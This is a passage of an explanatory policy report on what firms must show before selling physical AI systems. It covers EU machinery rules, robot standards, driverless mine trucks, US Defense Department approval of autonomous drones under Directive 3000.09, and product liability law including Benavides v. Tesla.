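Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objected that software which protects workers can kill them when it fails, and that rules written specifically for AI no longer directly cover machinery. The AI Act's duties for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, but workers will lose protection if the Commission's replacement rules are late or weaker. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that Germany, which has a large machinery industry, had pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industry.

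### Fees and queues

Little public evidence exists on what notified bodies will charge to assess learned safety functions, or how long firms will wait, because the assessment requirement has not yet taken effect. The European Union tells these bodies to consider the needs of small firms when setting fees, but sets no price. Some capacity already exists, as Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reported that TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, had gained recognition under the new regulation almost two years before it applies.

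Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association of notified bodies for medical devices had warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. Machinery may avoid the same shortage if few makers use learned safety functions, but the broader reading of "self-evolving" would increase demand for reviews. A queue for review would hurt a start-up with one product more than a large manufacturer that can sell its other machines while it waits.

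### Robots that fall over when they stop

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The first part covers the robot and the second covers the complete installation, because the same arm may be safe behind a fence and dangerous beside a worker. The new edition states the requirements for each safety function in more detail and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of the body. It treats collaboration as a property of the installation rather than the robot, so a start-up can't show that its arm is safe for every use by labelling it a "collaborative robot".

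The standard suits an arm that holds still when it stops. A humanoid balances by constantly moving its joints, so cutting its power makes it fall. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up releases about 600 joules when it falls, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from three metres. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that an emergency stop not create additional risks. The maker could have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but the robot would then depend on its balancing software during an emergency. If that software is learned, a simple certified layer can no longer bring the robot to a safe state by itself.

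In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A maker can sell a humanoid without such a standard, but it has to work out its own requirements and defend them. It is easier to keep people out of the robot's reach, as Agility Robotics did when its humanoid, Digit, began commercial warehouse work in areas separated from people. This makes the robot safer but gives up much of the advantage of a humanoid, which is meant to work where people do.

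### Why mines came before roads

Driverless haul trucks show how much a closed site can help a machine reach commercial use. Komatsu deployed its first commercial fleet at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and by 2025 Komatsu and Caterpillar had each deployed about 700 trucks. Some carry around 300 tonnes, so they would do far more damage in a collision than highway trucks, yet Aurora did not begin driverless highway freight runs between Dallas and Houston until 2025.

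The mine operator controls nearly everything the trucks meet. It surveys the roads, decides who may enter, trains those people, and fits other vehicles with transmitters that report their positions to the trucks. If access control reduces encounters with people from 100 an hour to one in 100 hours, the trucks' detectors can be 10,000 times as likely to miss a person in each encounter without increasing the number of accidents. Access control then becomes part of the safety case, because a broken gate could remove most of that advantage.

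A mine is also a single customer that can inspect the evidence, start with a few trucks and agree in a contract who bears which risk, whereas a robotaxi company can't make such an agreement with every pedestrian. But the customer has to do part of the safety work at each site, and a new mine needs its own survey, training and risk assessment. The trucks' record is also weaker evidence for learned software than it appears from the numbers, because the early fleets relied heavily on satellite positioning and mapped routes.

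European law will give firms another reason to prefer a closed site. Under the European Union's regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A firm that can rely on the enclosure alone doesn't need a learned detector for that purpose, so it avoids the assessment by a notified body that it might otherwise need. Bedrock's excavators work without barriers in the United States. To do the same in Europe, they would have to detect people reliably, and if a neural network did this, the company might have to convince a notified body as well as its customer.

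The regulation also requires remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines where relevant. The supervisor may start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. A contractor with one autonomous excavator would therefore still have to pay someone to supervise it, while a mine can spread that cost over dozens of trucks.

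## What must a company show before supplying an autonomous system to the military?

A company that sells drones to the US Department of Defense has to convince the department that they are safe and effective. The department writes the requirements, runs the decisive tests and accepts any remaining risk. How much the company must show depends on the weapon. A small drone that strikes a target chosen by a soldier can be approved fairly quickly, but one that chooses its own targets normally needs two approvals from some of the department's most senior officials.

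Suppose a start-up has built a prototype attack drone. It weighs 10 kg, carries a small warhead and uses a neural network to recognise vehicles.

### Who signs for the risk

The military's general safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) describes as a generic method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. An amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), was still current in June 2026. Slides from a 2024 conference of the NDIA, a defence industry group, reported 62 gaps in the standard and described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

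The start-up lists the drone's hazards and rates each for severity and probability. The worst hazard is probably the warhead exploding beside the soldiers launching it. The standard sets no maximum for this risk, but a more senior official must sign off on a greater risk. With the standard's example probabilities, a hazard that could kill someone is treated as follows.

| Probability over one drone's life | Risk level | Who must accept the risk |
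|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The official in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the troops who will use the drone must also agree to any serious or high risk.

Software that can set off a lethal hazard with no time for a person to intervene needs the most thorough checks, including analysis of the code. As with cars, analyzing the code reveals little about a neural network. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard gives little detail on specific ways to reduce a risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's standard. The start-up would probably keep the network separate from the fuze. Military fuzes usually have two independent locks, one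 of which may open only under the acceleration of launch. A drone that takes off gently needs a different signal to open that lock, so even this conventional part requires some engineering.

### Permission to fly and to connect

Each military service has its own airworthiness authority, which certifies its aircraft instead of the civilian aviation regulator. The authority draws on the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C (2014), and can tailor them, since a 10 kg drone needs much less evidence than a fighter jet. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft.

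The drone also needs a cybersecurity authorisation before it connects to military networks. An official reviews the drone's weaknesses and accepts the remaining risk, much as under the safety standard. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its existing authorisation process, with more automation and continuous monitoring. Guidance in force since 8 September 2026 may also apply if the start-up writes its code with AI tools, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

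### Tests against an enemy

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, distinguishes three kinds of test. The maker and the government both run developmental tests to find faults in the design. The government alone runs operational tests to try the weapon in realistic conditions before full-rate production. It also runs live-fire tests to see how well the weapon survives attack and how much damage it does.

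Some military performance requirements are much easier to demonstrate than a car's safety requirements. If the start-up wants to show that at least 90% of its drones reach their targets, 29 flights without a failure give 95% confidence. At an assumed $20,000 each, the drones would cost $580,000 if every flight destroyed one. Showing that the network attacks the wrong object at most once in 1,000 attacks is harder and takes about 3,000 test attacks without an error for the same confidence. The start-up could run most of these in simulation or without a warhead.

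Those numbers hold only if conditions stay the same, and an enemy deliberately changes them. Suppose a paint pattern that fools the network appears in one of every 10,000 test pictures. The failure would be rare on the road, but in a war the enemy could make it routine by painting the pattern on every truck. Similarly, if the enemy began jamming a new radio band, the 29 successful flights could become poor evidence of how the system would perform the next month.

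The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. It includes jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure. The directive also covers excessive caution. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and specifies that this does not mean never attacking. While a self-driving car can usually stop in uncertain situations, a drone defending a base may let an incoming missile through if it waits.

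### When the drone chooses the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If a soldier marks a particular truck on a screen and the drone follows and hits it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the soldier sends it to search an area for any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a tank model is too broad to count as a specific target chosen by a person. The two drones could be physically identical, so a software update could move the start-up's product into the stricter category.

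Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, limits the time and area of an attack, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the military can use the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and a full legal review.

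The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires officials to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so for now reviewers must judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from both senior reviews. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles and drones. If the start-up built an interceptor for this purpose, it could skip the reviews but not the testing. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

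Updating an autonomous weapon can require more evidence than updating a vehicle under California's mileage rules. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures requires two new reviews if it takes the weapon outside the original approval. Yet the directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. To reconcile these requirements, it calls for automated tests, wherever feasible, to check that an update has not weakened critical safety features.

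The directive binds the department, not the start-up, and bans no type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 revision as a clarification that imposed no major new limits. The Pentagon doesn't say which weapons have been through the reviews, so it is hard to judge how demanding they are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior official who told reporters that "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems". A newcomer therefore can't study earlier cases to learn what evidence was enough, whereas an established contractor may have been through a review itself.

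The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. A company that sells only such software could then need the senior reviews too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. A defence bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

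International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, a decision that imposes no new duty on the start-up. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out that any one country can block a result because the conference works by consensus.

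### Hurdles that have nothing to do with safety

A drone that passes every test may still not sell soon. The military services plan their budgets about two years ahead, so a prototype that succeeds in November 2026 might have no regular funding until October 2028. The start-up has to pay its engineers in the meantime. According to a summary by Legis1, GAO found that this budget process also encourages officials to commit money to large contracts before they understand what they need.

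A company also needs a government or contractor sponsor to get a security clearance for its premises, but without the clearance it may not be able to see the requirement it hopes to meet. Some contracts require an accounting system that government auditors accept, although small firms are exempt from the strictest rules and can often use simpler prototype agreements. Export controls limit which foreign engineers may work on a drone and which allies may buy it.

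The law also keeps Chinese flight controllers, radios and cameras out of military drones. This supply-chain rule can add to the validation work, because a network trained on pictures from one camera needs new tests with another.

Suppliers may also have to accept how the military uses their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

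### Five large contractors and some newcomers

By the Pentagon's count, the number of large prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by 2022. Validation of learned software can't explain this, because most of the mergers came in the 1990s, when budgets fell after the Cold War. Congressional auditors found that the number of small businesses with defence contracts also fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, even though the total value of their contracts rose. That decline is more recent, but it covers every kind of supplier, including many that sell nothing dangerous.

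New firms can still win important contracts. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, founded in 2017, and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build prototypes of its first uncrewed combat jets. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in a single funding round the following year, so its success doesn't show that a firm with little money could do the same.

Entering the military market costs less with small drones. The Drone Dominance Program, announced in December 2025, selects suppliers through trials in which soldiers fly the drones. The Pentagon planned to cut the number of suppliers from 12 to five over four rounds, while raising orders from 30,000 drones to 150,000 and lowering the price from $5,000 to $2,300 each. Even if every supplier passed the safety checks, the market would become concentrated because the Pentagon wants to place large orders at low prices.

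### How much of the delay is testing?

Major American weapons programmes take an average of over 12 years to deliver an initial capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The average was 10 years for the 82 programmes GAO examined in 2019. Both figures cover the military's costliest programmes, such as submarines and missiles, and include design and production, so they are a poor guide to how long a 10 kg drone would take to pass its tests.

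Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO's 2025 report calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes plans that were too optimistic from the start, and those plans would still be flawed without the tests. GAO does think the Pentagon could improve testing by involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and making more use of digital models. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

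The middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, is meant to deliver within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology, and GAO found that some were ending without a weapon the military could use. More broadly, GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that the most expensive weapon programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990.

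### Fewer people to check the tests

Hegseth has tried to speed up purchasing partly by reducing oversight of tests. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' operational and live-fire tests. He said it had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save over $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office had only 94 staff, so most of the savings would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors.

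GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed from oversight had been cancelled or merged, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so not every removal meant weaker checks.

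The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which matters for drones because jamming is one of the main threats to them. The staff also feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some tests. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026.

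These warnings come from people whose office was cut, and they describe a risk, not a measured rise in faults. The services still run their own tests, and the start-up's small drone might never have been on the office's list. The main loss is independence, because a service that wants a weapon now has fewer outsiders checking how it tests it.

Then, in November 2025, a memorandum directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who answers directly to the department's leadership. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The start-up may therefore deal with fewer offices,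 but it will have to work out which one now makes each decision.

### What waiting costs, and what haste hides

The argument for speed is strongest when troops already face a threat and have no good defence. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Test reports leave out the harm from withholding equipment, which such records could reveal, but the records also give officials a reason to approve equipment they doubt.

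The M16 rifle is a standard example of the opposite danger. The Army changed the gunpowder in its cartridges after early tests, and in Vietnam the rifles jammed in combat and soldiers died. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, failures like this led Congress to create the operational test office in 1983. POGO objects that the recent cuts ended the office's oversight of operational testing for the Army's new rifle. The M16 case also shows that an update that seems minor can make earlier tests misleading.

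Ukraine has bought drones much faster than the United States usually does. It simplified approvals during the war, and hundreds of firms now supply its forces. Front-line units tell makers within days or weeks when a drone stops working, often because Russia has changed its jamming. American drones that had gone through more formal testing did not always do better. The chief executive of Skydio, a US drone maker, acknowledged in 2024 that its earlier model had not been very successful at the front.

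Ukraine's experience supports frequent testing in real conditions more than it supports less testing. Ukraine does much of its testing in combat, which is affordable when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and a failed flight usually loses only the drone. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. A military could not learn that way with a large missile or an uncrewed jet. The evidence from Ukraine is also largely loss estimates and accounts by makers and soldiers. Ukraine has published little about how often its drones hit the wrong target, the failure Directive 3000.09 is mainly meant to prevent.

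## How does liability for accidents add to the burden?

American courts often protect a military supplier from lawsuits over a design that the government approved in detail, provided the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Makers of cars, trucks and industrial machines have no such general protection, so they can meet every regulation and still owe damages after an accident. Liability therefore gives firms a reason to do validation work that no regulator requires, and it adds costs such as insurance and legal defence.

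The maker is often the main target of a lawsuit even when someone else was careless. In the United States, for example, a worker hit by an autonomous excavator usually can't sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right. The worker can still sue the company that built or automated the machine.

### Negligence and defective design

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused the injury. American lawyers sometimes express reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. A firm is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

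*B < PL*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would have prevented and *L* the resulting harm. Suppose better night tests of a driverless truck would cost $2 million and remove a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so a firm that skipped the tests was negligent.

Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product can have a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from the design, a design defect, which every unit shares, or inadequate warnings. Since all copies of a trained network are normally identical, claims about learned software mostly concern design and warnings.

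The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida juries must judge a design by what engineers knew when the firm made the product.

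### Why a network is hard to argue about

If conventional software causes a crash, the claimant's expert may be able to point to the faulty line and write a better one. For a learned component, the alternative design is often another network trained on more data. Suppose a truck's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at night, and the expert shows that extra night images would have halved that rate. Even if the second network made no new mistakes, there is only a 50% chance that it would have recognised this victim. A civil claimant normally has to show a probability above 50%, so the claim would narrowly fail. The expert could test the retrained network on the crash recording, but a second training run on the same images might give a different result.

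The maker has difficulties too. It can't explain why the network missed the pedestrian, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The claimant can search the maker's test records for similar misses and argue that the maker knew. A good overall safety record helps the maker, but doesn't settle whether a better design was available for the situation in which someone died. The consumer-expectations test may be even harder to meet, because ordinary passengers probably expect a driverless car to see every pedestrian in plain view, and no maker can prove that it will.

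Claimants can avoid much of this by challenging the conventional decisions around the network, such as where the software may operate and how it checks that a driver is paying attention, rather than the network itself. The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* did this successfully.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

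Tesla's instructions restricted Autopilot to divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane road with a stop sign. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* explains that the car disabled Autopilot when a driver ignored its warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee's car had disabled Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

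WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* recounts that the judge dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before the trial. The trial was then about whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's marketing justified punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. Tesla (2026) reported to investors that the jury set total compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, so it owed about $243 million in total. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, McGee had already settled with the claimants, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

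Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed on 16 March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, insurers and other business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The claimants had proposed adding limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups object that these were not standard, and that the extra braking could cause rear-end collisions. They warn that makers will abandon safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added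 more.

The objection about braking is reasonable, but it hardly applies to limits on location. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, so both features were feasible, if uncommon. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

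The appeal could also reduce the award without changing the finding of fault. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap is about $128 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation counts, and $387 million if the full $129 million counts.

The case makes it risky for a firm planning its validation to write down an operational design domain and rely on customers to stay within it. Other cases offer less guidance because firms often settle, as Tesla did in another lawsuit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

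### Preparing for a lawsuit

To defend itself, a firm that uses a learned component has to keep records of each version of the network, its training data and the reasons for rejecting alternative designs. Sensor logs take up the most space. Eight cameras that together produce 480 million numbers a second would fill about 17 terabytes in a ten-hour day, at one byte per number and before compression. Most firms can't keep all of that for a whole fleet, so they must decide in advance which events to save.

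Missing records can damage a defence. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find crash data that the claimants' expert later recovered from the car's computer, The Washington Post reported. In another fatal-crash case, a family asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case in its favour, alleging that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over underbody impact test records (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). A court can demand a neural network's test records in the same way, although that dispute isn't about learned software.

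Thorough records can also help the plaintiff. In experiments with mock jurors published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that people tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Hand's formula calls for that comparison, so a firm that documents doing what the law recommends may be punished more heavily for it.

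Warnings cost little, but they don't protect bystanders, who never see them. Recalls can cost far more. A firm that has to replace a $500 sensor in 20,000 vehicles spends $10 million on parts alone. Some software faults can be fixed remotely for very little. Tesla had set aside $8.47 billion for warranty costs at the end of March 2026, but that sum includes ordinary repairs, so it doesn't show how much faults in learned software cost.

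Insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new driving system has no claims history. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. An insurer can use such data to justify a low premium. A newcomer with equally good software would have to pay more, because the insurer would be less sure of its risk until it had driven enough miles.

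The companies involved divide the risk by contract. A software supplier might agree to cover losses from detection failures, the excavator's maker those from hydraulic faults, and the contractor those from using the machine outside its permitted area. But an accident can have more than one cause. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance and the software also detects a worker late, the companies may spend years arguing over which fault mattered. Even when a supplier has agreed to cover a loss, it can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow.

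### Software as a product in Europe

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes it easier to sue over learned software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

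The directive defines software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the supplier of a defective driving network as well as the vehicle's maker. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker that can still update its software can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore has to keep looking for hazards after sale and test each correction.

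Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, the firm must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The firm can rebut either presumption, but it needs good records to do so. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the firm controlled the product.

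Another person's carelessness doesn't reduce what the firm owes the victim. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive provides only for compensation, so they could not have claimed the $200 million in punitive damages under it. It also excludes damage to property used exclusively for business. An excavator's maker would be liable for a worker's injuries, but not for a contractor's crushed generator.

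In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have added rules for other claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted it back, while a leading centre-right member thought the AI Act was enough. The withdrawal matters less for physical AI than for chatbots, because the product liability directive readily covers injuries caused by a car or robot.

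When an authorised car is driving itself, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives, and makes the authorised company answerable to the regulator. If the car asks the person to take over, responsibility returns to them after a transition period. This rule would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required his constant attention.

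Compensation follows an older law from 2018. The car's insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the self-driving car caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove that its software was defective. The insurer and the manufacturer argue about that instead, and both can afford experts.

### Jaw implants and small aircraft

Medical implants provide some of the best evidence that liability can suppress innovation. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants, each coated with a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost much more than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

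*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that abandoning them cost little. A maker of cameras or chips might similarly refuse to sell to a robot start-up if the orders were small and the possible lawsuits large. However, patents are an imperfect measure of useful products, and some of the lost designs may have been dangerous. Liability can also encourage innovation. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability reduced patenting of medical devices, probably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer ones.

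In 1994 Congress largely ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok separated the law's effect from general trends by using the fact that aircraft reached that age in different years. They found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% once an aircraft passed the age limit. Owners and pilots could no longer count on compensation from the maker, and apparently took more care.

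The result may apply to driver assistance, where the driver's attention still matters, but it has little relevance to robotaxis, whose passengers can do almost nothing to prevent a crash. Congress also kept makers liable to people on the ground, who are the closest equivalent to pedestrians around a driverless car.

The effect on production is harder to measure. American makers delivered about 17,800 small aircraft and business planes in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blaming liability, and resumed after the law passed. But total deliveries reached only about 2,800 in 2000, so liability probably explains only part of the collapse. Fuel prices and the large stock of used aircraft also reduced demand.

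### Firms with little to lose

Vitek's bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A firm can't pay more than it has, so if an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *h*, a firm with assets *A* expects to lose

*p × min(h, A)*

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. A large firm expects to lose $2 million a year, but a start-up with $20 million expects to lose only $200,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Extra tests that cost $500,000 a year and halve the risk would save the large firm $1 million a year and the start-up $100,000, so only the large firm has a financial reason to run them.

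Liability can favour large firms in some ways and small firms in others, since it makes it harder for a small firm to survive an accident but leaves it paying for less of the harm. Many people believe that liability favours large firms, and *Benavides* seems to support them. The award equals about half a percent of the $44.7 billion that Tesla held in cash and short-term investments in March 2026, but would bankrupt most start-ups. A large firm can also reuse its lawyers and records from one case to the next. However, large firms attract more claims, because lawyers look for defendants who can pay.

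One study suggests that the advantage of being small can affect how industries are organised. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) compared American industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazardous substances. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small companies in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Diseases from such exposure can take decades to appear, by which time a small company may have closed. A truck crash leads to a claim much sooner, so the effect is probably weaker for physical AI.

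Customers also limit the advantage, because a contractor that might itself be sued can refuse to hire a start-up without adequate insurance. A pedestrian has no such choice, so the problem is greatest for machines that endanger strangers. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. If the start-up had to insure the full $200 million, its premium would be at least $2 million a year. An insurer that could verify the extra tests might cut the premium by $1 million, giving the start-up the same reason to run them as the large firm has. If the insurer couldn't judge the tests, the start-up would pay the high premium whether or not it ran them.

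The burden of liability depends heavily on how much cover the law requires. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable for the rest of a victim's claim. California requires developers of autonomous vehicles to show that they can pay $5 million, about an eighth of Tesla's share of the compensation in *Benavides*. British motor insurance must cover injuries without an upper limit, which protects victims better but could cost a newcomer more.

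Such limits also affect how far lawsuits can substitute for approval before sale. The economist Parker Rogers has found evidence that they can do so for medical devices, but they probably work less well when the firms that cause the harm can't pay for it.

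## Why does the cost of validation favour large firms?

Much of the cost of validation is fixed. A $1 billion safety programme adds $10,000 to the cost of each machine if the firm sells 100,000 of them, and $1 million if it sells 1,000. A fixed cost of this size also limits how many firms can survive in a market.

### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

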